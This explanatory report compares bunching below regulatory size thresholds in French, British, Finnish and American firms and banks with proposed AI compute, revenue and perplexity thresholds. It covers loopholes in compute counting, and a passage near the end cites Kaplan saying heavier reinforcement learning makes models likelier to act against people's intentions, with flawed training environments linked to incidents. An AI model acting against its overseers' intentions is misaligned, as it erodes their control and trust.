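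The paper's best-known estimate is that the threshold costs France 3.4% of GDP. Hardly any of that comes from companies stopping at 49 employees. If wages could fall freely, the loss would be 1.3% of GDP, almost all of it time and money that larger companies spend on the duties. Lost output would be only 0.02%. The figure rises to 3.4% because French wages do not fall far enough to offset the extra cost, and about 140,000 jobs disappear. The calculation leaves out any wider benefits of the duties, such as fewer accidents. A regulator worried about the cost of an AI law should look first at the developers above the threshold, since those just below it may account for very little of it.

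Companies also seemed reluctant to grow past 49 employees. About 12% of those with 49 reported the same number a year later, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52. Hours per worker rose by 3.6% just below the threshold, and investment per worker also rose. Garicano and colleagues took this as a sign that companies were getting more work from their existing employees to avoid hiring more.

### Companies that were larger than they declared

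*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) checked the tax returns against social security records, in which employers list every employee with dates and hours worked. Those records determine people's pensions and benefits. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account of the research, adds that employers face heavy fines for errors in them, including a fixed sum for each wrong or missing line. When the researchers used the records to recalculate each company's size by the tax form's definition, the average headcount at the end of the four quarters, the spike at 49 disappeared.

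Many companies get their headcount wrong for innocent reasons. Even far from the threshold, only 10% to 20% declared exactly the number that the researchers calculated. But the share declaring too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Companies that had 50 employees were unusually likely to leave out exactly one, those with 51 to leave out two, and those with 52 to leave out three, so that each declared 49. The pattern continued until companies were leaving out more than 20. If inaccurate records were the only cause, companies that declared too many employees would have shown a similar pattern, but they didn't.

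Under-reporting carried little risk because the headcount on the tax form generally did not affect a company's tax, so inspectors had little reason to check it. Labour law uses a different measure, full-time equivalents, which outsiders cannot calculate without seeing employment contracts. A union looking for companies that ought to have a works council would therefore rely on the declared headcount, which is free online, so a false number helped companies avoid their duties.

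Companies took on the duties according to the headcount they declared, even when it was false. Among companies with a single site, the share with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when *declared* size reached 50, but did not jump when *actual* full-time-equivalent size reached 50. More than half of the companies with about 70 real full-time equivalents had not reported a works council election. Profit sharing showed the same pattern. Even a good-faith dispute over the count could take years to settle. In one case about profit sharing for 2005, two auditors disagreed over three months in which the workforce was within one person of 50, and France's highest civil court settled the matter in 2017.

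Companies had a real motive to declare fewer than 50 employees. Those declaring 40 to 49 made about €6,400 in profit per employee, compared with €5,300 above the threshold. That gap of €1,100 per employee comes to €55,000 for a company of 50. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about €40,000 of it to works councils and profit sharing. This is probably too high, because they put the council's budget, 0.2% of payroll, at €29,000. Fifty workers earning about €29,000 each cost €1.45 million, and 0.2% of that is €2,900. With this correction, the two duties explain about €30,000, more than half of the gap.

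Companies that under-reported their size do not seem to have stopped growing. Askenazy and colleagues followed companies that actually had 50 to 54 employees and compared those that declared fewer than 50 with those that did not. The under-reporters had grown faster beforehand and grew about as fast afterwards. Ten years later, they were almost as likely as the others to be above 50 in both sets of records. Because the two groups differed from the start, the comparison cannot show what under-reporting caused, but it is consistent with growing companies under-reporting to put off their duties for a few years.

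Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting mattered much, pointing to severe penalties and to 2,190 state inspectors, about one for every hundred companies with ten or more employees. But Askenazy and colleagues read thousands of pages of the labour inspectorate's reports and found no sign that inspectors verified company size. The inspectors were looking for workers whom employers had hidden entirely from social security. The rise in hours and investment per worker is also weaker evidence than it appears. If a company with 51 employees declares 49, any per-worker figure based on the declared headcount rises by 4% with no change in what the company does.

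The two groups still disagree about larger companies. Garicano and colleagues obtained similar cost estimates from payroll records, because their method relies mainly on the drop in the number of companies above the threshold and less on the spike at 49 employees. Askenazy and colleagues recalculated company sizes and found neither a spike nor a drop. The drop may still be real, but most of the spike came from companies changing the size they reported in response to the threshold.

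### British firms that register early

Some firms take on a threshold's duties before they have to. British businesses must register for value-added tax (VAT) once their annual turnover passes a threshold. Liu, Lockwood and colleagues studied linked VAT and corporation tax records from 2004 to 2014 in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*. They found that firms bunched below the threshold, but that almost half of all firms below it had registered voluntarily.

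The reason is that registration costs some firms money and saves money for others. A registered firm charges VAT on its sales and reclaims the VAT on its purchases. Suppose two firms each have annual sales of £80,000, and the VAT rate is 20%. One is a hairdresser that sells to households and spends £6,000 on supplies. If competition stops it from raising prices, it must hand over a sixth of its takings, about £13,300, and it gets back £1,000 on its supplies. The other is a parts maker that sells to factories and spends £48,000 on materials. It adds VAT to its prices, its customers can reclaim that VAT, and it gets back £8,000 on its materials. Before the cost of paperwork, registration costs the hairdresser about £12,300 a year and saves the parts maker £8,000.

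Liu and colleagues confirm this pattern in tax records. Firms were more likely to register voluntarily if they spent more on inputs, faced less competition and sold less to consumers, while firms with the opposite features were more likely to bunch below the threshold. Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *Efficiency and welfare costs of VAT; evidence from VAT notches* describes the two behaviours as contradictory only at first sight. An earlier draft, Liu and Lockwood (2016), *VAT notches, voluntary registration and bunching*, also reported "suggestive evidence" that firms bunched by under-reporting sales.

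AI developers may divide in a similar way. A laboratory that sells to banks and governments may have customers who expect a published safety framework and outside testing, in which case crossing the threshold would add little to its costs. A company selling a cheap app to consumers would gain less from meeting the same requirements. The comparison is limited because a VAT-registered firm gets money back from the state, while an AI developer gets, at most, a better reputation.

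### A threshold that slowed growth in Finland

Counting firms just below a threshold can miss most of its effect. From 1973 to 2009, Finnish firms with more than €50,500 of annual capital depreciation paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than firms below that level. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) uses records of every Finnish firm from 1996 to 2016 to study what happened when the government abolished the threshold. The threshold had reduced the number of firms above it by about 18%, and the shortfall extended to firms with more than eight times the threshold amount of depreciation.

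They explain this with a model in which firms are either small or large. Each year a fraction q of small firms become large and a fraction h of large firms become small. In the long run the share of large firms settles at

q / (q + h)

If a threshold deters a fraction p of the small firms that would have crossed it, q falls to (1 − p)q and the share of large firms falls too. Suppose that without a threshold, 2% of small firms become large each year (q) and 8% of large firms stop being large (h). Then 20% of firms are large in the long run. If the threshold deters a quarter of crossings, the long-run share is 15.8%, about a fifth lower. After one year, though, the share has only fallen to 19.6%. A firm that does not grow this year starts next year from a smaller base, so the effect builds slowly and spreads upward to sizes the firm would have reached much later.

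Jysmä and colleagues estimated p from how firms moved near the cutoff before the reform. They used p to predict how firms would be distributed without the threshold, and the actual distribution after the threshold was abolished closely matched the prediction. This is a much better test than fitting a curve across the distorted part of the data.

Jysmä and colleagues also estimate that the threshold lowered the employment, capital and value added of affected firms by about 10%. A standard before-and-after comparison of firms on either side of the line shows almost no effect, but it wrongly treats every firm below the line as unaffected. Some were small because of the threshold, and after it was abolished they grew past the old line. They estimate the share of such firms and correct for it. Nearly all of the 10% comes from this correction, which assumes that the numbers of firms above and below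 the line would otherwise have moved in parallel. If the assumption holds, these firms changed how they operated as well as what they reported, unlike most of the French companies with 49 employees.

### Banks that merge, share deposits and lobby

American banking law has several thresholds based on a bank's total assets. At $10 billion, a bank becomes subject to supervision by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and to the Durbin Amendment, a 2010 provision that caps the fee a bank collects when a customer pays by debit card. The cap cut these fees by about half at the banks it covered. A second threshold, for stricter rules meant to prevent financial crises, was $50 billion until Congress changed it in 2018.

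*Regulatory Tripwires* (Zywicki, 2026) reviews research on how banks respond to regulatory thresholds. Zywicki is a law professor who has long opposed the Durbin Amendment and calls for its repeal. His publisher, the International Center for Law & Economics, is a market-oriented research centre that takes money from companies, some with a stake in the issues it covers. The paper selects evidence to support an argument, but the studies it summarises agree on the main point.

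Zywicki reports that Alvero, Ando and Xiao estimated that crossing the $10 billion threshold costs a bank about 0.41% of its annual profit, and crossing $50 billion about 0.11%. They also put the cost at $50 billion at $4.16 million a year, enough to pay about 52 compliance officers. The two estimates for the $50 billion threshold seem inconsistent, because $4.16 million would be about 0.8% of profit for a bank of that size earning 1% on its assets. On either estimate the cost is below 1% of profit, yet banks still held down their assets to avoid it. They did so at the legal thresholds but not at other round numbers such as $20 billion or $40 billion, so rounding does not explain the result.

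Banks also changed how they grew after the 2010 law. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti found that banks spent longer with assets between $8 billion and $10 billion than before, then grew through the next $2 billion faster. Bindal and co-authors found that banks just below $10 billion were 13% to 30% more likely to buy another bank. This is probably because the duties cost about the same at $10.1 billion as at $15 billion, so a bank that has to cross the threshold does better to cross it by a wide margin. A sharp threshold can therefore encourage banks to merge as well as to stay below it.

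Many financial technology companies also avoid the threshold by offering accounts through partner banks with less than $10 billion in assets, which can still charge the higher card fees. When a partner approaches the limit, the company places further deposits with another small bank, so each bank stays below the threshold while customers still see a single service.

Zywicki also argues that a numerical threshold attracts lobbying. An early version of the Durbin Amendment would have applied from $1 billion in assets, and Congress raised the figure to $10 billion to win votes. Nobody offered a reason for that number beyond covering fewer banks. When two senators later proposed linking it to inflation, retailers' groups opposed them, because merchants gain when more banks have to charge lower fees. Zywicki thinks supervision based on a bank's actual risks would be less open to such pressure,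 but he gives no comparison to support this, and banks can also lobby over a risk rating.

Congress also left the $10 billion threshold fixed as prices rose. About 78 banks exceeded it in 2010, and about 130 do now. Zywicki attributes roughly 24 of the additional banks, less than half, to inflation. The rest grew in real terms or merged, so adjusting the threshold for inflation would have slowed the increase but not stopped it.

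### When bunching is strong and when it is hard to see

The size of the cost is a poor predictor on its own of how firms respond to a threshold. Banks reacted to a cost below 1% of profit, which is consistent with the square-root relationship in the compute model, where even light duties justify a small cut in compute. Garicano and colleagues found that the French duties that begin at ten employees added almost no cost per worker and had little effect. They estimated that the cost at the 50-employee threshold ranged from 0.8% of wages in business services to 3.5% in transport. In Britain, the same tax pushed some firms below the threshold and others above it.

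Bunching is stronger where people can easily change the measured quantity. A bank can sell loans or place deposits elsewhere, and a self-employed person in Pakistan could adjust their declared income more easily than an employee whose employer set the salary. Trimming a workforce to an exact number is harder, and few French companies seem to have done it. Companies instead changed the headcount they declared, which was easier.

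Weak checking therefore makes a cluster larger, and the cluster may then reflect misreporting rather than companies actually staying small. The French tax form and the social security records covered the same employees in the same companies, but only the headcount on the tax form, which was not checked, had a spike. Checking can also be a burden in itself. Spanish tax inspectors watch companies above a certain size more closely, and Garicano and colleagues cite research on Spain by Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez as evidence that some companies cheat on their returns.

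Researchers studying size-based labour rules in Italy, Portugal, Sri Lanka and India found that firms grew more slowly just below the thresholds, but they saw little or no clustering there. Garicano and colleagues suggest that overlapping rules, uneven enforcement or poor data may be responsible. In their model, measurement error about four times as large as they estimated for France would make the bulge at 49 employees almost impossible to see, even if companies behaved in exactly the same way. A smooth distribution of AI models around 10^26 operations would be similarly weak evidence that developers were ignoring the threshold, particularly if outsiders had to estimate most models' compute.

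### How far the evidence carries over to AI

Most of these thresholds applied to thousands of firms that grew slowly, and a company could stay near the line for years. AI developers grow much faster, and the Finnish model can show how much this matters. Crossing a compute threshold appears to be permanent under the FRONTIER Act, so h is zero. As long as each developer keeps some chance of crossing each year, the long-run share of large developers is then 100% whatever the value of p, and the threshold can only delay crossing. The average wait is 1/q years without the threshold and 1/((1 − p)q) with it. The table assumes that the threshold deters a quarter of crossings (p = 0.25).

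| Chance of crossing in a given year | Average wait without the threshold | Average wait with it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 67 years | 17 years |
| 10% | 10 years | 13.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 50% | 2 years | 2.7 years | 8 months |
| 80% | 1.25 years | 1.7 years | 5 months |

A threshold that keeps a slow-growing firm small for most of its life would delay a leading laboratory for a few months. Revenue thresholds differ in that a company can fall back below them, but fast growth shortens the delay there too. In the earlier example, a company was worse off with revenue between $500 million and $540 million than at the threshold. If its revenue doubles every year, it passes through that range in about six weeks.

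The leading developers also increase compute in large steps. If each new flagship model uses four times as much compute as the last, successive models are 0.6 orders of magnitude apart. In the earlier compute model with a $20 million cost, developers would cut a run back to the threshold only if they had planned it no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude above it. About one developer in three would ever plan such a run, and holding back would save it the cost of the duties for only one generation, because its next model would cross the threshold anyway.

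Scale is also worth more to these companies. Garicano and colleagues estimate that a French manufacturer with 49 employees would gain about €13,900 a year by growing to 59, before paying for the new duties. A firm can easily give up that amount, but a laboratory that depends on having the best model would lose far more by staying below a threshold. Real bunching is most likely at companies more like the French and Finnish firms, such as one whose product works nearly as well on a smaller model or one that expects to train a single large model and then stop.

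Rapid growth creates a separate problem when duties begin long after a company crosses the threshold. Silicon Valley Bank had more than $100 billion in assets by December 2020, but the $100 billion threshold applied to an average over several quarters, which the bank passed only in June 2021. Some stress-testing duties would have started in late 2024, but the bank failed in March 2023. According to Zywicki, Graham Steele, then a senior Treasury official, argued that the conflicting measures contributed to the failure. An AI rule with a similar delay could fail to cover a developer's most powerful model until a stronger one had replaced it, even if the developer had done nothing to avoid the rule.

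Fixed thresholds will also go out of date faster for AI than for banking. Inflation has reduced the real value of the $10 billion banking threshold by about a third since 2010. If the compute of leading models grows fourfold each year, a compute threshold falls by a third relative to those models in three and a half months. Legislators will have to revisit the number often, and companies will have a chance to lobby each time. Only a handful of companies are near the thresholds, so each would have a lot to gain from a small change in the wording. The thresholds in the federal AI proposal already changed between the discussion draft and the bill.

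Checking should be easier for AI, because so few developers are near 10^26 operations that a regulator could examine each one individually. But French labour inspectors could demand a company's full staff records, and the state had a nearly complete list of employees in another database. Companies still declared 49 employees because no official had the job of comparing their declarations with that list.

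## Training compute and company size as things developers can adjust

French officials could have checked a company's headcount by comparing two lists. Training compute is harder to check because regulators and developers disagree about which operations count. A developer's total can be low because it trained a small model, because it left some computation out, or because it derived the model from a larger one whose training involved most of the computation. Training a smaller model is a real response to a threshold, and leaving computation out is a reporting response. Deriving a model is partly both, since the new model is smaller but much of its ability comes from operations that the count may miss.

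### Which operations count

These questions hardly mattered when lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act. According to an article that Epoch AI wrote with members of Google DeepMind, 90% to 99% of training compute then went into pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since moved compute into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and into training separate models to grade those answers. They also use existing models to write training data for new ones. For phi-4, writing this synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training budget. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its larger "teacher" model's ability with 3% of the compute.

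California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not mention synthetic data or the teacher model in distillation. The AI Act's recitals are broader, covering every activity meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, and they name synthetic data generation as an example. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines take the same approach to cumulative compute. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly changes a released model's parameters, unless a specific exclusion applies.

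Suppose a developer trains a large teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it to help train a smaller one. The table adds up the smaller model's compute in four ways, using invented figures.

| What the count includes | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 7 × 10^25 |
| Also fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^25 |
| Also generating synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^26 |
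| Also abandoned runs and the teacher's own training | 3.2 × 10^26 |

The second row includes everything SB 53 lists, and the third adds what the AI Act names. Every total puts the model above the European threshold, but the first two put it below the American one. Epoch AI finds that current policies typically ignore the teacher's training, which is by far the largest item here. Ignoring it would not help this developer much, because American laws place most duties on companies, and this company crossed 10^26 when it trained the teacher. It would escape only the report due when it releases a new frontier model. The omission matters more if another company trained the teacher.

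Many companies adapt models that someone else trained. Under the July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification threshold is 10^25. A company that cannot find out the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. SB 53 has no such fraction. Read literally, it might count the original developer's training compute toward the total of a company that later fine-tunes the model. A start-up that made small changes to a very large open model would then be a frontier developer.

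A third is a high threshold, because much smaller modifications have produced large gains. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used reinforcement learning to raise one model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. OpenAI likely built o1 on GPT-4o, probably using less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and o1 scored 77% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Under the one-third rule, an outside company that made either improvement to a downloaded model would not have become a provider.

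*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven accounting principles, most of them meant to close loopholes.

| Principle | Reason |
|---|---|
| Count everything the developer spends on the project | Developers could otherwise move work into exempt activities, such as training a teacher |
| Leave out open resources that others made | Their compute is often unknown, and anyone can use them |
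| Leave out work that only reduces risks to society | Counting it would discourage safety testing |
| Allow reasonable estimates | A developer that pays to use another company's model may not know how much compute it used |
| Require an itemised report that auditors can check | Developers have to justify their estimates and exemptions |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | A project can be cheap but heavy on compute, or the reverse |
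| Update thresholds and counting standards regularly | Training methods change quickly |

The first principle would put the example model at 3.2 × 10^26. It conflicts with the only earlier public guidance, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, which would count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches. Casper and colleagues think the Forum's approach would let developers omit a large part of their work. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. They say this figure left out the stronger model that helped train it.

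The exemptions also create loopholes. If all open resources were exempt, a developer could publish a partly trained model and then exclude it from the count. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest counting anything the developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. The exemption for safety work is harder to police, since work that makes a model safer can also make it more capable. Casper and colleagues would require a written justification for each exempted item.

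They would also apply duties when a project passes either the cost threshold or the compute threshold. Under the state laws, a developer can avoid the heavier duties by staying below either the compute or the revenue threshold, whichever is easier. If passing either one triggered those duties, the developer would have to stay below both to avoid them. But lawmakers added the revenue condition to spare small companies, and an either-or rule would remove that protection.

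### Looking for a cluster in the data

No one appears to have published a test for bunching in the training compute of AI models. The main public data source for such a test would be Epoch AI's database of notable models. Kumar and Manning (2025) used this database in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* to forecast how many models will exceed each threshold.

| Threshold | Public models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
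|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

In April 2025, about 28 models were between the two thresholds. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about three would be in the top tenth of that range, just below 10^26. Chance would put seven or more there about 2% of the time, so researchers would need to find at least seven before they could reasonably rule it out.

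More models will arrive, but slowly. Kumar and Manning could not find a standard statistical distribution that clearly fits the historical sizes, which is a problem for any study that needs a counterfactual curve. They relied instead on a pattern in how developers divide their compute. In each year from 2017 to 2023, the share of all training compute that went into models of size m or smaller was roughly

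(m/M)^k

where M is the size of that year's largest model and k is between 0.9 and 1.1. When k is 1, models ten times as large receive ten times as much compute in total, so each order of magnitude contains the same number of models. That number works out at 2.3/s a year, where s is the largest model's share of all training compute. Apart from one outlier, s has been between 10% and 50%, which gives about 5 to 23 models per order of magnitude each year. The bin just below a threshold, a tenth of an order of magnitude wide, would gain somewhere between one model every two years and about two models a year. The earlier example of bunching assumed 50 models per order of magnitude, and those would take from two to eleven years to accumulate.

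The database also includes only models that are highly cited, widely used, expensive to train, state of the art or historically important. Kumar and Manning warn that this excludes many smaller models. The problem should be less serious near the thresholds, because any model that cost more than $1 million to train qualifies. At one dollar per chip-hour, 10^25 operations on the A100 chips described earlier would cost almost $9 million.

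Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Among developers of recent reasoning models, Erben and colleagues found that only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute. Outsiders have to estimate the other developers' compute, and their errors can hide a cluster. In the earlier example, ten developers cut their runs to just below 10^26. With exact figures, researchers would find about 15 models in the bin below the threshold instead of the expected five, and chance would almost never produce that many. But if only about two-thirds of outside estimates were within a factor of two of the truth, the estimates for those ten models would be scattered so widely that the expected number in the bin would rise only from 5 to about 5.2.

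Errors of that size are plausible. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each in a single training run, and many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Some of the models below 10^26 advanced the state of the art. If California's counting rule gives similar totals, most of the 2026 Claude models are not frontier models under the state's law.

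This is not evidence of bunching, because a developer avoiding the threshold would have no reason to go far below it. Anthropic has also asked Congress for a threshold ten times lower, which would cover more of its own models.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an early critique, contrasts compute thresholds with rules based on company size. Companies generally want to grow, but compute is a cost, and they will cut it whenever they can get the same result with less. A threshold gives them another reason to cut compute, so researchers would need to separate its effect from the cuts companies would have made anyway.

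Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, there was no American 10^26 threshold to avoid, because the Biden administration's executive order was no longer in force and Newsom had not yet signed SB 53. A likelier explanation than avoidance is that developers were getting more from reinforcement learning than from further pre-training. According to Epoch AI's joint article, the compute used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

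### What a convincing test would need

To tell whether developers stop just below a threshold, researchers would need the developers' compute counts, including those for models below it. Current laws mainly require reports on models above the threshold, so a regulator cannot see which developers stopped just short. A light duty to report compute from a lower level, perhaps 3 × 10^25 operations, would supply this information. The itemised reports that Casper and colleagues propose would also show what each developer left out of its count.

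Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training, before the run begins. Researchers could learn from these notices how much compute each developer had planned to use, which would be close to x₀ in the earlier model. But a developer that already knew about the threshold might have planned around it, so earlier budgets would be useful too.

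With these data, researchers could check whether a cluster of models looks like a response to the law. If it is one, it should stay at 10^26 as leading models grow, while a cluster with a commercial cause would probably move up with them. Similar clusters should not appear at other round numbers. In the United States, the models should come mainly from companies that have never crossed the threshold, because a developer that has already trained one larger model gains little by keeping the next one small. European duties attach to each model, so experienced developers would have more reason to keep a new model below the European threshold.

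Cloud providers' chip records would again help researchers tell whether developers had actually used less compute or only reported less. Researchers could multiply the number of chips by their running time and the speed they achieved, then compare the result with the developer's declared total. They could check this estimate against a second one based on the size of the model and the amount of training data.

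The Kumar and Manning forecasts extend trends from before the laws took effect, so they could provide a rough check on the total number of models. Kumar and Manning note that regulation might make companies less willing to release models above a threshold. But the forecast for 10^26 is so uncertain that the law would have to keep 44% of the expected models below the threshold, cutting the number above it from 81 to 45, for the count to reach the bottom of the forecast interval. Slower growth in computing could also cause a drop that large.

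### Revenue and research spending

Revenue is harder to redefine than compute. Companies already report it to tax authorities and investors, often after an audit, and most want to show investors a high number. SB 53 uses the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. Moving sales to a subsidiary therefore doesn't reduce the revenue that counts, and a small laboratory inside a large group counts as large if it trains a frontier model.

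Measuring revenue still leaves some room for judgement. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a developer's models through a cloud company, which keeps a fifth. The developer's accounts might show revenue of $600 million or $480 million, depending on which company its accountants treat as the seller. A well-drafted law would specify which figure to use. Delaying a sale can also keep revenue below a threshold, but a company that is growing quickly gains at most a year this way.

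Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue for basing thresholds on revenue instead of compute or training cost. They wrote for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. They start from the same accounting problem as Casper and colleagues but reach a different conclusion. Their example is a small model that DeepSeek built from one of Meta's open Llama models and the answers of a larger DeepSeek model. The final training run probably cost less than $1,000, but all the research behind both companies' models might have cost close to $1 billion. Appenzeller and Perault doubt that any rule can divide such costs fairly among the developers involved.

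They also estimate that up to 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run. If regulators count that spending, even a threshold of $100 million would catch start-ups that have raised large sums to compete with bigger companies. Revenue comes later, when a company has customers and can afford lawyers and auditors. They would set the revenue threshold high. The $5 million cutoff in a Colorado proposal, below which companies would be exempt, seems far too low to them. They think the $100 billion cutoff in a Texas proposal, 200 times California's figure, would still separate start-ups from large companies.

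This is a good argument about who can afford to comply, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory could train a very capable model, and use it internally or have it stolen, before selling anything. The accounting problem is also smaller than Appenzeller and Perault suggest, because a law can limit the count to the operations each developer performs or buys. Such a rule would miss some capable models, but every developer could calculate its own total.

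A threshold based on research spending would cover a laboratory with no sales, which has to pay for chips and staff before it can sell anything. But spending is easier to reclassify than revenue. A company that owns its chips spreads their cost over several years in its accounts, while one that rents them records the cost immediately. Both have to decide how much of the cost belongs to research and how much to serving customers. A federal tax credit gives American companies some reason to declare their research spending in full. This partly offsets the incentive to understate it to stay below the threshold, and a regulator could compare the figure a company reports under the AI law with the one on its tax return.

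### The dispute over 10^25

In its June 2026 Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either have $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also said that the compute needed to train a dangerous model might fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities could make sense.

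The word "either" means the test covers laboratories with large spending and almost no sales, which the FRONTIER Act leaves in its lowest tier. But if only revenue from AI counts, a software company that adds an AI assistant to an existing subscription would have to decide how much of the price came from the assistant. California avoids this problem by counting all revenue.

In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Some critics thought the bill too weak. Hashim objected that outside evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would need a court order to block a dangerous model (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, thought the bill covered too many companies. He asked in a post whether 10^25 was still the frontier and wrote that the bill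 "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his objections that the threshold was about 100 times lower than the roughly 10²⁷ operations used to train leading models, and that compliance would burden small developers more than large ones. Any fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A cost of $4 million a year is 0.8% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual sales and 0.04% for one with $10 billion.

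The forecasts give Sacks some support, since Kumar and Manning expect about twice as many models above 10^25 as above 10^26 by the end of 2028. But training one of those models would not be enough to bring a developer under the June framework. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending would be exempt however much compute it used. If the bill keeps both conditions, the small companies Sacks worries about would have no duties until they had grown large. More of them would reach that size over time, because the framework adjusts the revenue figure for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry.

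His estimate of the frontier also looks too high for at least one leading developer, given McCandlish's disclosure a few days later. If most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations, then they used less than ten times the compute of a 10^25 threshold, and a threshold of 10^26 would have missed some of the best models. That is a fairly strong reason for Congress to prefer the lower number if it wants to cover the most capable models.

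A training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have little effect on how much compute large developers use, because few would give up a competitive model to stay below it. Whether a company had to comply would depend mostly on its revenue and research spending, and any bunching just below a threshold would probably appear in those figures.

Congress could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 models a year would be within one order of magnitude of the largest, with little change through 2028, so legislators would not have to revise the number as models grew. But a developer's duties would then depend on a rival's compute, which the rival may keep secret.

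### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI has suggested measuring the trained model instead of the computation that went into it. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pre-training loss, from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and *perplexity* is another way to express it. If p is the probability that a model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next, then

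loss = average of −ln(p)
perplexity = e^loss

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A model that always gives the correct next fragment of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a developer would cross a perplexity limit by going below it.

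On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Companies would have to demonstrate their safeguards before each step, and the limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grew.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute because it reflects more efficient training. If a developer trains an equally good model with a tenth of the operations, the model's compute falls but its perplexity does not change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one such measure, and quotes a commentator from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who prefers it to compute for this reason. A perplexity limit might catch models that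 a compute threshold misses, such as Anthropic's models below 10^26 operations.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details. Loss ignores everything a model learns after pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

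A limit would also give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this makes a model more likely to act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held for leading companies, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it holds for them, and companies that could no longer improve pre-training might find faster ways to improve everything else.

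Kaplan's remaining objection is that the reported loss is easy to game. A developer could change its training so that the reported loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost. In the earlier model of the developer's choice, this would make k, the cost of moving away from the preferred figure, close to zero. F would be very large, because a company at the limit could not train a better model until it had met the safety condition. Almost every developer that wanted to pass the limit would therefore have a reason to adjust its figure instead.

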